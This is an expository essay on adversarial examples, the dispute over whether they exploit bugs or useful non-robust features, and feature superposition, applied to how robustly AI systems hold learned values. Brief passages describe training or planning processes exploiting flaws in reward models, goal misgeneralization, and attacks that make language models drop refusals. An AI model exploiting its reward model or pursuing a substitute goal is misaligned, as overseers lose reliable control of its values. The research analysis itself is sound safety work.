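# What Adversarial Vulnerability Implies About How Robustly Learned Values Are Represented

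## Adversarial examples, and what it would mean for a value to be robustly learned

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though people still judge it as they did before. In the familiar case, an attacker takes a photograph that a network labels correctly and shifts the brightness of every pixel in a carefully chosen pattern, by an amount too small to notice. The network then confidently gives the wrong label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported the effect in image classifiers and introduced the name. Researchers have since found similar examples for language models, robot controllers and programs that play Go.

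Much of this research treats the effect as a security problem, but the effect also bears on what a network has learned. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared classifiers that do well on ordinary test images to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up until somebody visits the wrong spot. The same doubt applies to a learned value, meaning a standard acquired in training that ranks outcomes or actions and guides behaviour. A system could pass every ordinary test of its values and still have either of two problems. It could have learned something other than what its developers meant, or it could have learned the right thing in a form that is easily disrupted.

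### Classifiers, features, activations and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the products to get a score, and returns "bird" if the score is above zero. A neural network stacks many of these weighted sums, with simple non-linear operations in between. The intermediate numbers it produces are its activations. A feature is a function of the input that the model computes and uses for its output, such as how furry the picture looks or how much it contains of a faint texture that no person would notice.

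Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's outputs are. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, points out that the same calculation works on an image's pixels. If we hold the weights fixed and use the gradient to change the pixels so that the loss rises, the model does worse on the resulting picture. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of this kind, moving every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

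### A linear example

Take the simple classifier above, with inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and 3,072 weights that all have size 0.05, some positive and some negative. A picture scores +4, so the answer is "bird". An attacker may move each input by at most 0.03, which is about 8 of the 255 steps in ordinary image files. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change takes 0.0015 off the score, and together they take off

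$$0.03 \times 0.05 \times 3072 \approx 4.6.$$

The score falls to about −0.6 and the answer flips.

If shifts of the same size have random signs, most of them cancel, and the score typically changes by $0.03 \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.08$. The picture still scores about +4. The aimed change has roughly 55 times the effect of the random one, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs, reaching about 388 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

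The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an exact method for reversing a linear score. It shifts each input against the sign of its weight by twice the absolute value of the score, divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Here the shift is 8/153.6, or about 0.052, and it changes the score from +4 to −4.

Real networks show the same gap between aimed and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. With aimed changes about a sixteenth as large, it got every digit wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise helps little. Their digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of attack images, and still misclassified 86.2% after they added random shifts of the attack's size to its training pictures.

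Their conclusion that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly goes further than the example can support. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined deep networks along the attack direction and found significant non-linearity even within small perturbations, and more than along random directions. The arithmetic explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why a particular deep network is sensitive to a particular pattern.

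### Budgets and transfer

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attacker may make, under a stated measure of size. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an input $x$, subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, so that the classifier's answer changes while the true class stays the same. The subscript $p$ sets the measure of size. With $p = \infty$ the budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single pixel, as in the linear example, and with $p = 2$ it caps the overall distance between the original and altered pictures. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one specific wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

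Small changes to an image can still fool current models. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. They had full access to the model's internals and changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. In 38% of image pairs, the model named an object from a different picture, confirmed that this object was present and denied that the object actually shown was there.

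Transfer means that an adversarial example made for one model also misleads another. Szegedy and colleagues observed it even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, which was surprising because one would expect accidents of training to differ between networks. Transfer is common, but its rate varies between models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which one standard attack built on the network ResNet-50 fooled that network 99.9% of the time. The same images fooled VGG-16, a network with a broadly similar design, 57.9% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, 14.5% of the time. A stronger method raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for the vision transformer.

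### From pictures to values

People judge whether an image classifier has made an error by looking at the picture. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow stressed that an error is a departure from correct behaviour, and that human labels are only the best available approximation of what is correct. For values, the available approximation is much weaker. Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, and researchers commonly use another language model to decide, which may itself be open to attack. A reader's comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that asking people for verdicts on arbitrary situations is slow and expensive, and that people's own implementation of their values may have adversarial examples too.

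A "small change" is also harder to define for text than for pictures. A limit on how much the pixels may change roughly ensures that the picture still shows the same thing. Attackers need some such limit, because a classifier that answers "dog" after someone paints a dog over a cat has made no mistake. A rule against producing harmful text applies whatever the prompt, so Rando and colleagues argue that no distance between prompts marks a meaningful limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five levels of freedom an attacker might have, from changes no human can detect to any input at all. Most attacks on language models' safeguards belong at the unlimited end.

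The attacker may be a user who wants a forbidden answer, a training process with no intentions, or the agent itself. Suppose a developer trains a system to score well with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score answers. Each training step moves the system towards answers with higher scores, including answers whose scores are too high by mistake. An agent that plans by looking for the action its learned value ranks highest runs a similar search itself, and can find actions that are ranked too high by mistake.

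In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI subjectively rated a system trained against a learned reward model as having a high incentive to exploit that model and a medium ability to do so. It rated the incentive as low for a system that only imitates demonstrations. Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. For values, this seems to be the more natural description.

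### Three senses of a robust value

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. "Robust" here means insensitive to minor perturbations in the surroundings.

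Two details of this account matter for values. First, robust behaviour need not be successful. Someone who consistently holds a city map the wrong way round reliably gets lost, but the map still represents the city. Second, Yetman's conditions concern states that track how things are, not states that set how things should be. Applied to a value, they cover the judgement "this request is harmful" but leave open whether the system acts on that judgement. It therefore helps to separate three senses in which a value can be robust.

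*Invariance* means that the judgement stays the same when the input changes in irrelevant ways. A good test also includes relevant changes, because a model that always gives the same answer is invariant without valuing anything. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes such a test on clinical dilemmas. Models' choices were stable under paraphrase, while reversing the ethical valence raised the average rate of changed decisions to 23%. Invariance fails on other tests. *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to measure models' values, found that the order of the options changes which one a model picks.

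*Control* means that the judgement still governs behaviour under pressure. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten language models a standard values questionnaire and then had them choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts. The models' choices barely depended on the wording of the prompt, but the values the models reported correlated only weakly with the values they acted on, at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 human participants.

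This could reflect a flaw in the questionnaire rather than a failure of control. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24), which suggests that self-description is a poor guide to whatever standard a model uses. Huang and colleagues also did not try to change the models' choices by adversarial means, which a test of control in the sense meant here requires.

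*Correctness under search*, the most demanding of the three, means that the judgement stays right on inputs found by searching for the highest score. Suppose the linear classifier rated plans instead of pictures. Within 0.03 of any plan, a search would find a variant that scores 4.6 higher, so a plan rated −4 could be changed slightly and pass as acceptable without being any better.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs offers little protection against adversarial examples. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which a network learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in high-dimensional space. It made no errors on 10 million random samples, but most of the axes of its decision boundary were in the wrong place. It therefore misclassified some points on the spheres themselves, all of which the random sampling had missed.

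### Three diagnoses, and how to tell them apart

When a learned value fails one of these tests, the cause might be any of three.

Training may have produced a *substitute standard*, different from the intended one but just as predictive on the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains adversarial examples in image classifiers this way, arguing that training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including features that a small change can reverse. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar failure in an agent trained to collect coins in a game. In new conditions, the agent was still good at getting through the levels but no longer went for the coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" only if the system was capable of pursuing the intended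 goal, which rules out failures caused by incompetence.

Alternatively, the model may have the right standard, but that standard may only weakly control its behaviour. Language models that refuse harmful requests may be an example. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that a model's internal representation of harmfulness is more robust than its decision to refuse.

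The remaining possibility is a *disturbed standard*, where the model represents the right thing and uses it, but interference from other features, or some accident of the particular network, corrupts its judgement on certain inputs. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that encode them overlap, and an attacker can activate many unrelated features whose small overlaps add up. Stevinson and colleagues established that such overlap is enough to make a model vulnerable, though models can also be vulnerable without it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much interference in ordinary models as in models trained to resist attacks.

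If attacks transfer widely between models, one-off accidents of a single network are a poor explanation for them. But transfer does little to distinguish between two other explanations. Ilyas and colleagues expect it because different models learn the same fragile features, while Stevinson and colleagues produce it from interference alone. In Stevinson and colleagues' small synthetic networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features in different models converged.

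A better test for a substitute standard is to train a new model only on the attacker's changes and see whether it does well on ordinary data. If it does, the changes carried a real pattern. Testing the original model on new but natural inputs also helps. A model with a substitute standard should pursue the wrong thing competently and consistently, whereas one with a disturbed standard should fail mainly on unusual combinations of features.

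To identify a weak tie between a model's judgement and its output, researchers have to look inside the model while it misbehaves. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations. If the probe still classifies the activations as "harmful" while the model complies, the judgement has apparently survived but no longer controls the output. If the classification flips, a disturbed standard becomes more likely. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that a successful probe is harder to interpret than it looks, mainly because a network can contain information it never uses. Yetman therefore emphasises intervention, which means altering the internal state and checking whether behaviour changes as the state's supposed content predicts.

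More than one of these diagnoses can be true at once. Ilyas and colleagues say that fragile features need not be the only source of adversarial examples, and a single model could have a slightly wrong standard that is also stored with interference and loosely connected to its behavior. For values, the hardest diagnoses to tell apart are probably a substitute standard and the right standard disturbed by interference. When the goal is a coin in a game, anyone can check whether the agent pursued it. To show that a model has the right standard for harm or goodness despite interference, a researcher first needs an independent account of that standard, and human labels provide one only for cases people have already judged.

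## The mislabelled-image experiment and the dispute over bugs and features

A tiny change to a picture of a dog can make a network classify it as a cat. The change might add a feature that correlates with cats in the training pictures, or it might exploit an accident of that network's weights. If a learned value failed in a similar way, the first explanation would mean the model had learned a substitute for the intended standard, while the second would mean it had learned the intended standard but the change had disrupted it.

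In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tried to settle whether adversarial examples are bugs or features by training new networks only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels. The new networks did surprisingly well on ordinary pictures. Later experiments leave little doubt that some adversarial examples exploit useful features and others are bugs. Researchers still disagree, mostly about how common each kind is and what makes a feature useful.

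### Useful features and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover the case of two classes, with the label $y$ written as +1 or −1. A feature $f$ assigns a number to each picture $x$, scaled so that its average is 0 and its average square is 1. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture:

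$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful non-robust feature has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the robust condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It helps predict the label on ordinary pictures, but under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that a linear feature's robust usefulness equals its ordinary usefulness minus the budget times the feature's sensitivity to the worst change. A feature with usefulness 0.6 and sensitivity 2 has a robust usefulness of 0.4 when the budget is 0.1, and −0.4 when the budget is 0.5. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore also depends on the budget.

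Goh also found two ways to build a useful non-robust feature. One is to add up many features that are each fragile and nearly useless. The other is to blend a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The blend meets the definition, but its usefulness comes from the robust part. The definition alone therefore does not capture what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and their argument depends mostly on their experiment.

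### Training on the wrong labels

The experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, goes as follows.

1. Train a network normally on the original pictures and labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Change each picture slightly so that the trained network assigns it to the target class. The budget is an overall distance of 0.5, which comes to a little over 2 of the 255 brightness steps if the attacker spreads it evenly over the picture.
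4. Replace the correct label with the target. A person looking at the new training set sees ordinary cats labelled "deer".
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, in the normal way.
6. Test the new network on unmodified test pictures with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues did the same with restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine classes such as dogs, birds and crabs. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified test pictures.

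| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with fixed targets has lower scores but is stronger evidence, because its training set consistently pairs what a person can see with the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would call cats deer and fail the test. Instead, the network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would get 10%. When Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, the network matched only 16.2% of them, which indicates that it had mostly learned from the perturbations.

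A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the construction using an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on the worst inputs the developer can find within a budget. Such a network should have few non-robust features for the attack to flip. A new network trained on the resulting pictures predicted the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so this time it did learn to call cats deer.

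The result extends beyond everyday photographs to medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five medical image datasets. New networks scored well above chance on all five, for instance 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where chance is 50%.

### Removing the non-robust features

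If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues tried this using an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture, adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the training picture, and gave it the training picture's label. Features that the network does not use should then be useless for predicting the label.

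Normal training on this "robustified" set gave 85.4% accuracy on ordinary test pictures and 48.2% under attacks with a budget of 0.25. Normal training on the original pictures gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Changing only the data made the network much harder to fool, though it was still far easier to fool than an adversarially trained network, which scored 82.5% under the same attacks.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, conclude that no single part of normal training, such as the network design or the training algorithm, can fully explain adversarial vulnerability, because the same methods produced a robust network on different data. The strength of this argument depends on how robust that network was. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested networks trained on robustified data against stronger attacks. When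 the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, one of these networks kept only 12.4% accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simple case in which the examples of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and both clouds have the same shape. For a classifier fitted to such data, distance is relative to how much the data vary, so a step counts as large if it goes in a direction in which examples hardly differ. For the attacker, distance counts equally in every direction, which stands in for the human notion of a small change. The theorem expresses the extra loss that the attacker causes as a mismatch between these two measures of distance. For a given total amount of variation, the loss is smallest when the clouds are perfectly round, because the two measures then agree up to scale.

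The classifier in this theorem has learned the data distribution exactly, so more data or better training would not improve it as a statistical model. It is vulnerable only under a measure of similarity that played no part in its training.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that lack the property Ilyas and colleagues had found. The method uses the network $f$ under attack and ten other networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, all trained on the same task from different random starting weights. For a picture of class $y$ and a target class $t$, the attacker looks for a nearby picture $x'$ that makes the following sum small:

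$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

The loss $L$ is low when a network gives the stated answer. The attack therefore has to fool $f$ while leaving the other ten networks correct. If a perturbation added real signs of a deer, the other networks should detect them, so the second term penalizes such perturbations.

The attack still fooled its own target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as a standard attack (99.6%). But it fooled freshly trained networks, which had played no part in making the examples, only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment:

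| Attack used to make the training pictures | Transfer to new networks | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the non-transferring pictures, the new network learned to call cats deer, as a person would have. In the row for the standard attack, the network followed the visible features more than the perturbations, whereas in the original experiment it did the opposite. Nakkiran used a smaller network and limited the change to each pixel instead of the overall distance. With a limit on overall distance, the network slightly favoured the correct labels, at 33.2% against 27.3%. Which kind of feature the network follows more seems to depend quite a lot on such details.

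Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The task is to tell all-black squares from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a much larger network on 10,000 squares until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test square. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile later while memorising the wrong labels.

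Engstrom and colleagues accept all this in their reply. They had meant only that fixing the bugs would not get rid of adversarial examples, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Nakkiran agrees that some are bugs and others are features. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that Nakkiran's result fits their own account of transfer. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target pictures, the designs that learned the most from them were also the ones that the original attack fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples are an extreme case of this pattern, since they hardly transfer and networks learn nothing from them.

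Bad labels and too little data, which the squares might suggest are the causes of bugs, cannot fully explain them. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that, for a certain class of learning problems, a normally trained network generalises well but has almost no accuracy under small attacks, even with unlimited data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes interference between overlapping features as an explanation, and this does not require label noise either.

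### Leaks and copies

Several critics accepted the results of the original experiment but explained them differently. One explanation is that the perturbations contain faint traces of robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by only 0.1. When the new labels are chosen at random, the feature starts out unrelated to them, but the attack shifts it slightly towards the assigned label in every image. A new network could pick up this weak correlation and learn to recognise cats from the robust feature.

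In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the leakage by training a linear classifier on ten features that are certain to be robust. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-target pictures, so leakage could account for a good part of the original 63.3%, and possibly more, since a linear classifier gives only a lower bound. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that is the figure for restricted ImageNet.) On the fixed-target pictures, the same classifier got 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concludes that the fixed-target result probably comes mostly from non-robust features.

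In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, let it label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these mislabelled pictures alone reached 49.7%. Wallace also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels then recognised 91% of digits. One explanation is that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, and the new network partly copies that network. In a related effect, which researchers call subliminal learning, language models pass on preferences through unrelated data.

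Engstrom and colleagues answer that the copying works between different network designs, so the new network must be copying features, and that copying useless features would not produce a useful network. Their better argument is that the first network also agrees with the labels on Nakkiran's non-transferring pictures, yet a new network trained on those pictures does not recover the first one. If copying were the whole explanation, the two sets of pictures should give the same result.

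*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) adds a geometric explanation. It assumes that natural pictures lie on a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures, and that the boundary between "cat" and "guacamole" runs close to this sheet, just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attack pushes cat pictures down through the boundary and guacamole pictures up through it. A new network trained on the displaced pictures with their new labels learns that "cat" lies above and "guacamole" below. Its boundary ends up almost where the old one was, so it classifies the original pictures correctly without needing any hidden sign of cats or guacamole. Nakkiran's examples seem hard for this account to explain too, since they also cross the first network's boundary.

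### Where non-robust features stop being useful

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that predicting labels is a weak test of whether a network can learn anything about cats from a feature, since a meaningless mark added to every cat picture would also predict the label. They propose that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under several kinds of training. Besides normal training with labels, they tried three methods without labels: matching differently altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise.

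They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done. They trained networks on each version by all four methods, then measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the class from a network's activations. A score of 1 means the restricted pictures worked as well as the originals. Robust features scored 0.791 in the worst case across the four methods, and non-robust features scored 0.307. The original measure, which uses only training with labels, had given almost equal scores, 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones.

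Attacks likewise transferred well between different network designs that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks of the same design that had learned by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and not "real" features.

This shows less than the title of their paper suggests. The non-robust features came from a network that had learned from labels, so it's not very surprising that they help most with predicting labels. Li and colleagues report that non-robust features taken from the other kinds of network also transfer poorly. Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features predict labels on new pictures, and that claim still holds. But the objection seems right if the question is whether a network has learned what a cat is, because a feature can be a true regularity of the dataset and still have little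 to do with the thing the label names.

Other results support the same conclusion. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images with blur, noise or altered contrast, and features that had helped on clean images hurt performance on these. On retinal scans, a normally trained network's score fell from 82.9% to 27.7%, while the score of an adversarially trained one, which relies less on non-robust features, fell from 72.6% to 60.9%.

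Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, found that on 4 to 5% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a normally trained network was wrong and a comparable robust network was right. Removing the finest detail from these photographs corrected 31.8% of the errors in their main test. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the photographs were selected partly for the normal network's errors, so any alteration that changes borderline answers will correct some of them. Trimming 2% from the edges of all the photographs removed about a third of the group and added about as many others, as one would expect if many of the cases were borderline.

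### Transfer as a way to tell bugs from features

If bugs belong to one network and features to the data, then other networks can be used to test which one a perturbation exploits. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) do this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train four more networks in the same way as the one under attack, changing only the random starting weights. They average the four networks' outputs on the original picture and on the perturbed one, then divide the distance between the two averages by the typical gap between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the average output about as much as swapping a cat for a deer would. A value near 0 means that the average output hardly changed, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

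They counted how many successful attacks on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a value below 0.10:

| Largest change per pixel value | Network's accuracy under attack | Successful attacks with a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Very small perturbations mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones almost always manipulate features. This explains much of the earlier disagreement. The perturbation budgets common in this research are large enough that a standard attack manipulates features, and Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to make it exploit bugs instead.

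Two further findings suggest that the measure reflects a real difference. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images, standard examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of non-transferring ones went back to the correct label. They also tried a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of attacks with low values of the measure from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to manipulate features stayed at an overall distance of 0.38, so a remedy for bugs can leave the features as fragile as before.

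The measure also helps to explain why robustified data gave such poor robustness. In a replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on such data kept 2.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks had values below 0.10, so most of them still used non-robust features rather than bugs, even though the data had been cleaned. Crawford and colleagues think that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, and that a dataset cannot force a network to use only the robust combination. If they are right, even carefully cleaned training examples do not determine which features a network will learn.

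Four networks with the same design, data and training method may well share a weakness, as Stevinson and colleagues' small networks did. A measure based on transfer would count that weakness as a feature of the data, but only the relabelling experiment shows whether the weakness carries information about the labels.

A failure to transfer can also mislead if the attack changes a network's activations instead of its input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that give the same output for every input but store their intermediate results in rotated coordinates. Any attack on the input works equally well on both, but an attack on the activations of one will usually do little to the other. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the typical effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, or 1.2% for 4,096 dimensions. The vulnerability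 would look like an accident of one network under the transfer test, even though both networks have learned the same function.

### What each side would predict for a learned preference

Someone could train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then edit the worse answer in each pair slightly until the model scores it higher. They could record the edited answers as the better ones, train a new reward model on these reversed pairs, and test it on ordinary pairs with human labels.

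If preferences are like the features Ilyas and colleagues describe, the new model should agree with people more often than not, because the edits would have added something that correlates with human approval in the training data, perhaps a certain tone or length. The same edits should also fool reward models trained on other comparisons from similar people, and averaging several reward models would help little. If the weaknesses are bugs, the new model should learn the reversed preferences, the edits should fail on a model trained from a different random start, and averaging should remove most of the problem.

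The results of Crawford and colleagues suggest a mixture of accidents specific to one model and patterns that many models share, with the balance depending on how hard someone searches. If reward models behave like image classifiers, light edits would mainly find the accidents, and heavy optimisation would mainly find the shared patterns. That would weaken averaging across models as a defence, because training a system against a reward model is a heavy search.

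Even with correct labels, a model could learn a substitute for the intended standard. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target result can be applied in reverse. If an attacker perturbed every training picture towards the next class but left all the labels correct, the resulting network should give the wrong class 43.7% of the time, calling cats birds. By the same reasoning, human comparisons could teach a model to prefer something other than what people were judging, even if every verdict were sound.

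The experiment would need several changes before it could test any of this. The original relies on the perturbed cat still looking like a cat, but editing an answer may make it better or worse. People would have to judge every edited pair again, and the experiment could use only the pairs for which their verdict stayed the same.

The results are also harder to interpret when there are only two possible answers. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues could score the new network separately on correct labels (43.7%) and shifted labels (16.2%), because it could also give eight other answers. With only two, the scores always add up to 100%, so a result of 50% could mean that the model learned nothing, or that it learned both the visible features and the edits and they cancelled out.

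The new model's starting point matters too. Mouton and colleagues trained their networks from scratch because pretrained weights would have brought in features from elsewhere. Reward models normally start from a language model that already has a lot of information about what people like. A new reward model might do well on the test because the reversed pairs brought out information it already had, not because it learned anything from the edits. A fair version of the experiment would need a control model trained on the same pairs with random edits of the same size.

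Even a clear success would not show that the model had learned the right standard, because the test consists of more human judgments, which may share the bias that the edits exploited. For example, if raters tend to favour longer answers, a model that has learned to value length will pass.

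## Interference between features that share directions

The third explanation, interference, attributes adversarial vulnerability to how a network stores its features, whereas the dispute over bugs and features is about what an attack adds to a picture.

### Superposition

A layer with 100 activations has 100 dimensions, so at most 100 directions can all be at right angles to each other. Superposition means storing more features than that, so some of their directions overlap. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. Networks can have a lot of superposition with little interference because high-dimensional spaces contain very many directions that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, positive or negative.

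Stevinson and colleagues write a layer's activations as $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction. Reading feature $j$ back along its own direction gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference. Models very commonly read more values from a representation than it has dimensions. For example, the image classifier ResNet-18 reads scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B reads scores for over 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096.

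Suppose a layer stores 500 features in 100 dimensions, with a typical overlap of 0.1 between features. An ordinary input contains only a few of them. If five features other than the target are present at strength 1, their contributions to the target's reading mostly cancel, and the interference is typically $\sqrt{5} \times 0.1 \approx 0.22$. The network can remove most of this interference by subtracting a small amount from every reading and treating anything below zero as absent.

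Now an attacker shifts 400 of the other features by only 0.025 each, up or down to match the sign of each overlap. The target's reading changes by

$$400 \times 0.025 \times 0.1 = 1.0,$$

so the target looks fully present although its own value has not changed. The whole shift, measured across the feature values, has length $\sqrt{400} \times 0.025 = 0.5$. Spending all of that on the target itself would have raised its reading by only 0.5. With random signs, the same 400 shifts would typically change the reading by $\sqrt{400} \times 0.025 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, which the network would ignore.

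### Toy networks

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to pass a list of feature values through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. These networks store more features when the features are rarer in the data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, as superposition formed, attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's length became more than three times as damaging.

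This is only a correlation, and the number of features may confound it. A network that stores more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use.

The measure of superposition, features per dimension, is also questionable because it depends on the scale of the weights. It is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, so in many networks doubling a layer's weights would quadruple it without changing any classification. This is less of a concern in the toy networks, which use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so doubling them would spoil the reconstruction. Elhage and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on scale, and it gave broadly similar results.

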